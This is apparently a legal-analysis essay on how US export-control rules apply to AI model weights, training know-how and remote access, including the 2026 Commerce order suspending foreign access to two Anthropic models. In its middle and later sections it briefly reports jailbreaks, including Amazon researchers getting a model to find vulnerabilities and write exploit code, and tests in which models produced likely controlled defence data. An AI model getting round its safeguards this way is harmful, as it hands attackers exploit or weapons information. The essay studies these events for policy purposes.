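Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept some of the Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for making advanced chips and the worldwide reach of a rule on advanced chips made abroad.

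### Chip design under the November rule

The November rule covers some chip-design technology, but not training know-how. It restored earlier licence requirements for advanced computing items and added requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster, these requirements extend to related software and technology. A lab can therefore expect to need a licence to send the design of the arithmetic unit in its listed chip to an independent contractor in Singapore. An exclusion covers certain recipients whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, if the exporter reports the transaction.

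The lab can show the design to a Singaporean designer in its California office without a licence under the regional-stability requirements if an exemption from October 2022 still applies. BIS exempted deemed exports from those requirements when it created its advanced-chip controls that month, and the summary of the November rule lists no change to this. Before showing her the design, the lab should check the exemption in the amended section 742.6. It should also check whether the design falls under one of the older national-security entries, which have no such exemption.

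The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to show that their products fall below the limits in 3A090.a. These changes affect designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is located, in countries that face a licence requirement for advanced chips. A US lab that designs its chips in the United States is not the main target.

A separate control applies when a company knows that advanced computing items will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It also covers associated technology, but would rarely affect a lab that shares a chip design only with its own engineers.

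### How BIS could list training know-how

BIS could control a lab's know-how without adding it to a control list, by sending the lab an is-informed letter. A list entry would apply to every company, and BIS has several ways to create one.

Congress gave the government a specific power over emerging technologies in the 2018 Act. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, an interagency process identifies emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and Commerce then sets controls on them. The process must take three factors into account:

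1. how far foreign countries are developing the technology;
2. how export controls may affect its development in the United States;
3. how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries.

The first factor weakens the case for controlling methods that Chinese developers already use, but not for controlling a recent discovery that only one American lab has made. The second counts heavily against a control that interferes with research teams, since leading labs employ many foreign scientists. The third is difficult for the government because know-how is hard to trace, and an engineer who moves to a foreign competitor can repeat the main idea from memory.

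Congress also requires notice and comment as part of this process, although it allows interim controls. A control under section 4817 must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public which emerging technologies it should control and gave AI as one example, including neural networks, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. It never adopted a general control on those fields. BIS relied on its broader power to maintain the control list when it adopted 4E091, and it noted that the 2018 Act allowed it to act without prior notice and comment. It could use the same power to control training methods.

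The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not be the agency that decides. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

### The temporary category and satellite imagery

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can quickly control an unlisted item by placing it in a temporary category, 0Y521. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so 0D521 is software and 0E521 is technology. BIS's *15 CFR Part 774* has a separate supplement for these items. To use the category, the government must find that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. A classification lasts for one year unless BIS extends it.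 If BIS hasn't moved the item to another entry when the classification expires, the item returns to EAR99.

In January 2020, BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery. The entry covered only software with a graphical interface in which a user could mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples. The software also had to adjust the examples for differences in scale, colour and rotation, train a deep convolutional neural network on them, and use the trained network to find similar objects in other images.

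BIS required a licence for every country except Canada, including for deemed exports, with no exemption for regular employees. A mapping company in Colorado with covered source code would have needed a licence to show it to an Indian or British engineer on a work visa, but not to a Canadian. As with any deemed-export control, the engineer could still run the compiled program. BIS also didn't list the related technology in 0E521, so the company could explain an idea behind the program without a licence, provided the idea wasn't listed elsewhere and the company didn't show the engineer the code.

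The 2020 control covered software used to train a model, not the trained model's weights, so in that respect it is a closer precedent for training know-how than 4E091. A similarly narrow description would be difficult to write for frontier AI. BIS would have to describe a valuable training method precisely enough for companies to recognise it, and the published description might reveal part of the secret. Methods also change quickly, so a precise entry could be out of date within months.

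BIS could try a broader entry for technology required to develop any closed model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the meaning of "required" would be a problem. A technique that keeps very large training runs stable helps a developer reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would probably qualify. A data recipe that makes the model much better at mathematics does not increase the number of operations, so on a strict reading the entry would not cover it, even if competitors would value it more than the stability technique. A threshold based on what the model can do would fit the purpose better, but companies would find it harder to apply before training was complete.

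BIS would also have to decide whether to include an exemption for foreign staff like the one for 4E091. That exemption would leave a control on training methods affecting mainly visitors, short-term workers and transfers abroad. Without it, as in 2020, a lab could need a licence for nearly every foreign researcher who works on the listed method.

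## What counts as a release to a foreign researcher

If a foreign researcher at an AI lab has permission to open thousands of files but reads only a few dozen, then under the EAR the lab has released to her the technology and source code in the files she read, and generally nothing from the rest. This distinction seldom affects whether the lab needs a licence, because most training know-how is EAR99. It matters when a list entry, an embargo or an is-informed letter applies, because the lab then has to work out who has received what.

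### Revealing technology

Under section 734.15, a release happens through inspection or through a spoken or written exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave hearing and touch as examples of nonvisual inspection.

In the preamble to its 2016 rule, BIS explained that an inspection must reveal technology to count as a release. A visitor who sees a machine briefly doesn't necessarily learn how to build it. Having "theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing. BIS received three requests in comments to make this more explicit in the regulation, but it thought the intent was already clear. A lab can rely on the word "reveals" in the regulation, but the statement about theoretical access appears only in BIS's explanations.

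A Brazilian engineer who walks past a colleague's screen showing the settings for a training run probably learns nothing, but if she stops and notes them down, she has received technology. A lab can rarely prove what someone noticed or remembered, so its best evidence is usually a record of the files each person opened.

It is less clear whether an unopened copy counts as a deemed export. BIS defines a deemed export as "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code, and it kept "otherwise transferring" in 2016 because releases are only one kind of transfer. If a lab puts its training code on a foreign engineer's laptop and she never opens it, the lab has revealed nothing, but it has arguably transferred the code to her. However, the next paragraph of the regulation, which determines the country of export, mentions only releases. A cautious lab would treat a delivered copy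 as a deemed export.

The definition also depends on who tells whom. If the Brazilian engineer invents a training method herself, nobody has released it to her. Explaining it to a Canadian colleague would be a release to a foreign person, but explaining it to an American colleague would not.

### Passwords and other access information

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has separate rules for "access information", which it defines as information that lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. Its examples are decryption keys, network access codes and passwords.

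Under section 734.19, a person who hands over a password needs the same authorisation as for the material itself if they know that handing over the password would result in an unauthorised release. Under section 734.15(b), a person who uses the password to cause a release, even to themselves, needs any authorisation that the release requires. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that section 734.15(b) has no knowledge requirement, so a user can violate it without realising that the material was controlled.

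BIS wanted to put responsibility on the person who causes the release. If a hacker breaks into a database, the hacker has released the technology, and the company that stored it is an unwitting victim. But the company would be liable if it had conspired with the hacker or stored the technology knowing that the hacker would take it without a required licence.

A lab therefore can't always rely on the argument that theoretical access isn't a release. Suppose BIS requires a licence to show a model's weights to any foreign person. A manager then needs authorisation before giving an Indian engineer the decryption key so that she can examine the weights. If she only moves encrypted files between servers and has no key, the lab has released nothing to her, provided the encryption meets BIS's standards.

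### What kind of item are model weights?

The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, so a lab needs to know whether its weights resemble technology, source code or object code. Giving a copy to a foreign colleague in California is a deemed export if the weights are technology, but not if they are object code.

Weights have little in common with source code. Nobody writes them or turns them into object code. Engineers change a model by adjusting its weights, much as they change a program by editing its source, but they do so by training the model further and usually can't say what any one weight does.

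The comparison between weights and object code is more persuasive, because both are long strings of numbers that a machine can use and a person can't read. Someone who copies either one gets a working product without learning how its makers built it. In its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as "software programs", but it described the weights separately, as numerical parameters that training adjusts. A file of weights also does nothing by itself. A separate program has to use the numbers to carry out the model's operations, so in this respect the weights are more like a table of settings.

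Model weights can count as technology, because a table of settings can be technology if someone needs it to produce or use an item, and nobody can run a particular model without its weights. BIS treated weights as technology in its short-lived ECCN 4E091. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that BIS exempted deemed exports to permanent regular employees of certain companies. BIS would not have needed that exemption if it had thought weights were object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover.

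Commentators mostly agree that model weights count as technology. Rozenshtein describes weights as the technology item itself, and the Harvard Law Review concludes that access to them is probably a technology release. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes more tentatively that the international definition of technical data includes models, formulae and tables, and so could conceivably include trained AI models. The word "models" is weak evidence, because according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it has been in the EAR's own definition since at least 1996.

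Technology is the most likely classification for model weights, so a lab should assume that giving a foreign colleague a copy is a deemed export. A court could reasonably disagree, though. A model can't run without its weights, but a compiled program can't run without its object code either, and BIS doesn't treat object code as technology for that reason. BIS has also withdrawn the only list entry in which it classified weights.

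### Five researchers

The table covers five foreign researchers at a lab in the United States, and assumes that the lab keeps its work secret.

| What she does | What she receives | Is there a release? | How sure is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses a data recipe | Sources, proportions and the reasons for them | Yes | Very sure |
| Reads training code | Source code | Yes | Very sure |
| Has permission to copy weights | Nothing until she uses it, then the weights | Not before she uses it, but probably afterwards | Sure before, fairly sure afterwards |
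| Prompts an unreleased model | The model's answers | Probably not of the model, but possibly of technology in an answer | Disputed since June 2026 |
| Runs a chemical, biological or cyber evaluation | Answers, test prompts and reports | Yes, if they contain technology that is not public | The rule is fairly clear, but applying it is hard |

Describing the data recipe to a foreign researcher becomes a release once the description is detailed enough. A colleague reveals very little by telling her that the team removes low-quality web pages, since developers everywhere do this. But if he tells her which filter the team uses, how strict it is and what share of the data is computer code, she could use that information to build a model.

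**The training code** is released once she reads it. If she only types a command to start a training run, the code stays on the server and she may see nothing except a progress report. If an internal chatbot with access to the repository shows her forty lines of training code in an answer, the lab has released those lines to her just as if she had opened the file.

**The weights** are the clearest example of theoretical access. A lab may allow many engineers to copy them, but it releases nothing to those who never do. An interpretability researcher who loads the weights and examines individual parts of the model has probably received technology. An engineer whose script copies the weights from one company server to another is a harder case, but she probably hasn't received them if she never opens the files or takes a copy for herself.

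### Prompting a model on someone else's server

The fourth researcher types a question and reads the answer, without seeing the model itself. The Commerce Department nevertheless treated this kind of access as a release in its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing support the opposite conclusion.

In the first, BIS (2009) considered companies that let customers run programs on the companies' computers over the internet. It concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider doesn't send the customer any commodity, software or technology. The provider also doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. But any non-public software or manuals it sends the customer are subject to the EAR. BIS also warned that a US provider may need a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain weapons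 work.

The 2011 opinion was about a cloud provider's own foreign staff, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its servers. BIS reasoned that the provider was not an "exporter" of this material and so would not make a deemed export if a foreign network administrator monitored it. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are otherwise an exporter. The opinion is of little help to an AI lab for its own research, because it dealt with technology that belonged to customers and the lab owns its training code.

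BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of the researcher at her keyboard. Users could run a complete application in the cloud without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even where the application was listed encryption software and the user was a foreign government. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this view literalist, because the user gets the same benefit as someone who has installed the program. BIS did add that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain why.

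By this reasoning, a lab that lets a foreign researcher prompt a model has not exported the model to her. This holds even if the weights count as technology, because she doesn't receive them. The reasoning is also consistent with BIS's 2016 position that, apart from two provisions, the EAR do not control services as such.

The opinions don't settle the matter. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that the opinions depend on their facts and concern the duties of cloud providers. The 2009 opinion also assumed that the provider couldn't see what the customer's program did, whereas an AI company supplies the model that writes the answer and can usually see that answer.

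The government could also argue that a login for a model is a "software key" under section 734.19(b), which BIS added in December 2024. Under that provision, a key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program. But BIS also calls these "software license keys", which suggests it means codes that unlock a copy of a program. Even if a login did count as a key, that alone would not make giving one to someone in California a deemed export.

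Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and the bill was still pending at the end of June. It would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of an item over a network when the person and the item are in different places, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Read literally, the bill's definition of remote access would include a foreign researcher in San Francisco prompting a model on a server in Oregon.

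Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

### Distillation

The best argument for treating access to a model as a release is that a user can copy the model's abilities without receiving its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Harvard Law Review predicts that the government will make this argument, and notes that Anthropic itself has warned about foreign developers such as DeepSeek using distillation to copy its models' capabilities.

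In reply, the essay compares distillation to reverse engineering object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS doesn't treat giving someone object code in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat session a release. BIS's statement about theoretical access supports the same conclusion.

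This is a good reply for an ordinary user, such as a foreign researcher who asks a model to find a bug. It is weaker for someone who has collected ten million answers, because her access is no longer theoretical. BIS also expressly excluded object code from the deemed-export rule, and no such exclusion covers answers. A large set of answers is training data for the second model, so it might itself count as technology.

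Even if someone distils a model from its answers, the lab would have released only the answers. That person still doesn't have the original model's weights or know what data recipe its developers used. Distillation is therefore a reason to look at what users collect, but it hardly justifies treating the first prompt as an export of the whole model.

### When the answer is controlled technology

A model's answer can be controlled technology even if the model itself is not. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definitions in the EAR and the ITAR depend on what information is about, not on whether a person or a machine produced it. If an engineer would need a licence to explain a listed manufacturing process to a foreign colleague, a lab may need one for a model's explanation of the same process.

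The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested whether models could produce information of this kind, working with an ITAR expert who had previously assessed for the State Department whether particular items were ITAR-controlled. The group asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of defence articles. Every model produced information that would probably qualify as ITAR-controlled technical data in at least one category.

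The test showed that the problem exists, but the group didn't measure how often the models gave such answers or build anything to check whether they were correct. The group also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the controls, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The result depends on an expert's judgement, not an official ruling. It also concerns the ITAR, so it doesn't directly show how often an answer would need a licence under the EAR. However, the testers didn't try to bypass the models' safeguards, and someone who did might have obtained more.

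Many of a model's answers repeat public information, which the published exclusion covers. But a model can also combine facts from scattered sources, or work out a step that none of them contains. The resulting instructions may be new even if every fact behind them is public. A reply to one user doesn't publish the new material, because nobody else can read it.

The fundamental research exclusion may not cover a model's answer either. A customer who asks how to make something isn't necessarily doing research. An evaluator at the lab is doing research, but if she must keep the answer confidential, she isn't free to publish it, as the exclusion requires.

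A lab releases a model's answer when the model shows it to someone, not when the model becomes able to give it. According to the Harvard Law Review, answers that don't yet exist look like another case of potential access. Outputs are therefore a weak basis for controlling all use of a model in advance.

It is less clear who is responsible for a model's answer. Just Security argues that the company should count as the exporter, at least for a closed model that it developed and offers to users, because it decides who has access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could still be liable if a user tricked the model. But section 734.15(b) also covers people who cause a release to themselves, and a user who defeats a model's safeguards resembles the hacker in BIS's example. The company would struggle to present itself as an unwitting victim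 if its own tests had shown that the model gave such answers.

### Chemical, biological and cyber evaluations

An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon may be trying to obtain the very information that export rules control. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes tests in which evaluators hold long conversations with a model, ask it short technical questions and set it multi-step tasks. A foreign colleague can receive controlled information by helping to write the prompts, reading the answers or studying the final report.

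A foreign researcher who reads a model's test transcripts doesn't always receive controlled information. If the model refuses to answer, the refusal contains none, although an expert's detailed prompt might contain some. A score, such as seven correct answers out of ten, isn't information that anyone needs to make a weapon. A lab can therefore usually show a foreign colleague the scores while it checks whether the transcripts contain controlled information.

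Whether a lab needs authorisation to show a foreign evaluator a transcript of a biological test depends heavily on which rules apply. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the EAR require no licence for some biological technology going to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. A lab may therefore be able to show a British evaluator a transcript that it couldn't show a Chinese evaluator without a licence. If the information falls under the ITAR, the lab needs authorisation for the British evaluator too, because the exemptions for close allies exclude controlled information about biological agents.

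Experts have to classify transcripts, and getting an authorisation can take a month or more, but labs often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, so that companies wouldn't have to apply for individual licences.

American evaluators face a different uncertainty, because the EAR restrict US persons from providing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, even when no export takes place. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that an honest safety test shouldn't count as such a service, but they want BIS to confirm this.

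A cyber evaluation may produce a working exploit and an explanation of how to develop it. The explanation could be listed technology for intrusion software, even if the model itself is general-purpose and unlisted. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure may not cover a foreign evaluator who receives the explanation only to measure the model's hacking ability.

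## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Neither model was on the Commerce Control List. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and lasted 18 days. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

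### The executive order and the release

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models. Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so that officials can study its hacking abilities. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the President could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from Congress, which the order did not invoke.

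Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

### The letter of 12 June

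In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to apply for a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

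Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, and HSF Kramer reports that it had 90 minutes to comply, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Americans lost access even though Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut them off. Foreign governments lost access too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later.

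### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick based the letter on a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not describe the evidence for that risk.

Outside the letter, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, meaning it had bypassed the model's safeguards. The official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer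 product ahead of safety, as Rozenshtein recounts.

Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that if every company had to recall models over flaws this small, nearly all new releases would stop.

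Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

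If those tests are accurate, they are good evidence against the claim that this jailbreak gave attackers something new, but they are weaker evidence of what a better jailbreak might have exposed. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

The government has not published its own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of the risks. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is therefore unclear what CAISI had concluded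 before 12 June.

### The letters of 26 and 30 June

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Its main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

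He did not mention Fable 5, so the original requirement still applied to it. On 30 June a third letter ended the requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that a licence was "no longer required", including for deemed exports.

| Who wants access | After 12 June | After 26 June | After 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
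| Anthropic's foreign employees, to Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Anthropic's foreign employees, to Fable 5 | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| Listed organisations' foreign employees, to Mythos 5 | Licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Other foreign persons, to either model | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence needed |

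For four days, an Indian researcher at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. This difference probably reflects the order in which the two sides reached agreement, since it is hard to explain as a ranking of risks.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. It had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

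The models are still subject to the EAR even though the licence requirement was withdrawn, because their weights are unpublished. BIS could therefore impose a new requirement with another letter.

### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS may tell a company that it needs a licence for specified exports of any item subject to the EAR. To do so, BIS must see an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

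Critics see a mismatch between the order's ban on all foreigners and the rule it relies on, which concerns military intelligence in named countries. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to worry about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground "without precedent". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that BIS has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, but that these usually concern particular customers.

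The government's best reply is that the rule also covers diversion. A Chinese intelligence agency could pay someone in Singapore to open an account, so a licence requirement for China alone would be easy to evade. Semafor had reported that officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

That reply works better for foreign customers than for foreign staff. A British engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office isn't obviously more likely than an American colleague to pass a model to Chinese intelligence. A release to her would count as an export to the United Kingdom, which is not one of the countries in the rule. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 requirement, but he attributed the change to new safeguards and progress in the talks, not to any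 error in the first letter.

### The emerging-technology power

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act's provisions on emerging and foundational technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The provision allows interim controls and lists informing a person that they need a licence as an example, so Commerce may impose such a control by private letter.

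Section 4817's interagency process and public comment should come first. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. They also asked whether other public models had the same capabilities and whether other developers would receive similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

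Kessler told the committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters "don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as licence applications. This is a reasonable answer for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't address section 4817, where Congress wrote the interagency process into the statute. The government could argue that interim controls are meant for threats that can't wait, but section 4817 provides for them as controls on technology that has already been through that process.

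The letter needed only one valid ground, and section 744.22(b) looks like the stronger of the two. But neither ground changes what counts as an export. If prompting a model on Anthropic's servers does not release the model's technology, as BIS's older cloud opinions suggest, no licence requirement on exports could cover an ordinary user, though one could still cover someone who received a copy of the weights. As Rozenshtein notes, the weights never leave the company's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign employees. The order therefore had better legal support for restricting a few of Anthropic's own staff than for restricting its hundreds of millions of users.

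### What the order means for the exclusion

Both grounds operate through the EAR, so a company that receives such a letter can first check whether the item named in the letter is published or qualifies as fundamental research. If so, the letter imposes no licence requirement on that item, even if the government is right about the danger.

Anthropic could not rely on the fundamental research exclusion for either model, because it kept the weights secret and had no plan to release them. It would have had only a weak argument that selling the public access to Fable 5 amounted to publication, and no plausible argument of that kind for Mythos 5, which the public could not use.

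The order also showed that EAR99 status gives little protection. On the morning of 12 June, Anthropic could ordinarily let an Indian employee use Fable 5 without a licence. By that evening it needed one, although BIS had not amended the control list or published a rule.

Lutnick's order concerned two named models. He did not decide whether training know-how needs a licence or how section 734.8 applies to a company's research. On the natural reading, a Brazilian engineer at Anthropic could still discuss the data recipe for Mythos 5 with her team after the order, but she could not use the model even for trivial tasks. A foreign competitor would learn far more from the recipe than from using the model, so the distinction makes much more sense if officials were worried about hackers using the finished model than if they were worried about rivals learning to build one.

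Mayer Brown gives two readings of the order. The broader one is that foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also need licences. The narrower one is that BIS was trying to address these models' offensive capabilities, not claiming authority over AI models in general. The 26 June exemption for Anthropic's staff fits the narrower reading better.

A future letter could name training know-how directly, for example by requiring a lab to get a licence from BIS before releasing the technology for developing its next model to any foreign person. The lab would have to stop discussing its unpublished data recipe with foreign staff that day, because the recipe is subject to the EAR. If the lab has told an interpretability team in writing that they may publish everything they learn about the model, their findings can be outside the EAR. The team could keep sharing those findings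 with foreign colleagues, but not the weights or code they used. Without a record of that permission, the lab would struggle to show which discussions could continue.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. Some of Legion's developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

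Legion argues that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argues that Fable and its answers are "informational materials" protected by the Berman Amendment. The second argument is weak because the amendment limits only emergency sanctions powers, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act. It would matter more if the government defended the order under its sanctions powers, but Harvard Law Review finds those powers an even weaker basis for the order, partly because of the amendment's protection.

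No ruling on Legion's claims had become public by early December 2026. A week after Legion sued, the third letter gave it most of what it wanted, and federal courts normally dismiss a case once the challenged action has ended. Legion could reply that the government remains free to do the same thing again, and could cite Lutnick's reservation of the right to adjust the requirements. Even if the case survived, Legion would probably have to show that the department had acted clearly outside its powers, because Congress exempted BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review. Courts rarely accept such claims.

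The case might have tested whether using a model remotely is an export. Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed five months before the order. According to Mayer Brown, the bill would apply only to items subject to the EAR, so it would cover closed models but not published ones. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access concerns advanced chips and does not answer the question for models.

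### Voluntary review after the order

On 26 June, the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. No is-informed letter to OpenAI about the model is publicly known, but BIS does not publish these letters.

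The administration reportedly finished the framework for reviewing new models in early August and declined to publish it. The law firm Paul, Weiss had warned that the benchmarks that determine which models the framework covers might be classified. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced in September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. The framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

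Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, he argued that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. Kessler's testimony supports him. When a Democratic congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that do not follow the order's process.

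There is still a legal difference between this practice and a licensing law. A company that skips the review breaks no export rule unless it receives a letter and ignores it. A letter can restrict only exports, including deemed exports, so it can't forbid a company to sell a model to American citizens. In June this limit made no practical difference because Anthropic couldn't tell its American users from foreign persons. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. If it can reliably identify foreign persons, it could respond to another letter by cutting off only them, which might have little effect on its American customers.

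## What licensing would mean for foreign researchers at AI labs

If BIS required licences for a frontier lab's training methods, the lab would have to keep many of its researchers away from those methods until BIS had approved each person. Frontier labs do not publish how many foreign persons they employ, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many researchers this would affect.

### How many researchers are foreign persons

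According to Just Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

Many of those researchers are not foreign persons. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page. The 70% includes immigrants who have become US citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share of foreign persons must be lower, perhaps much lower.

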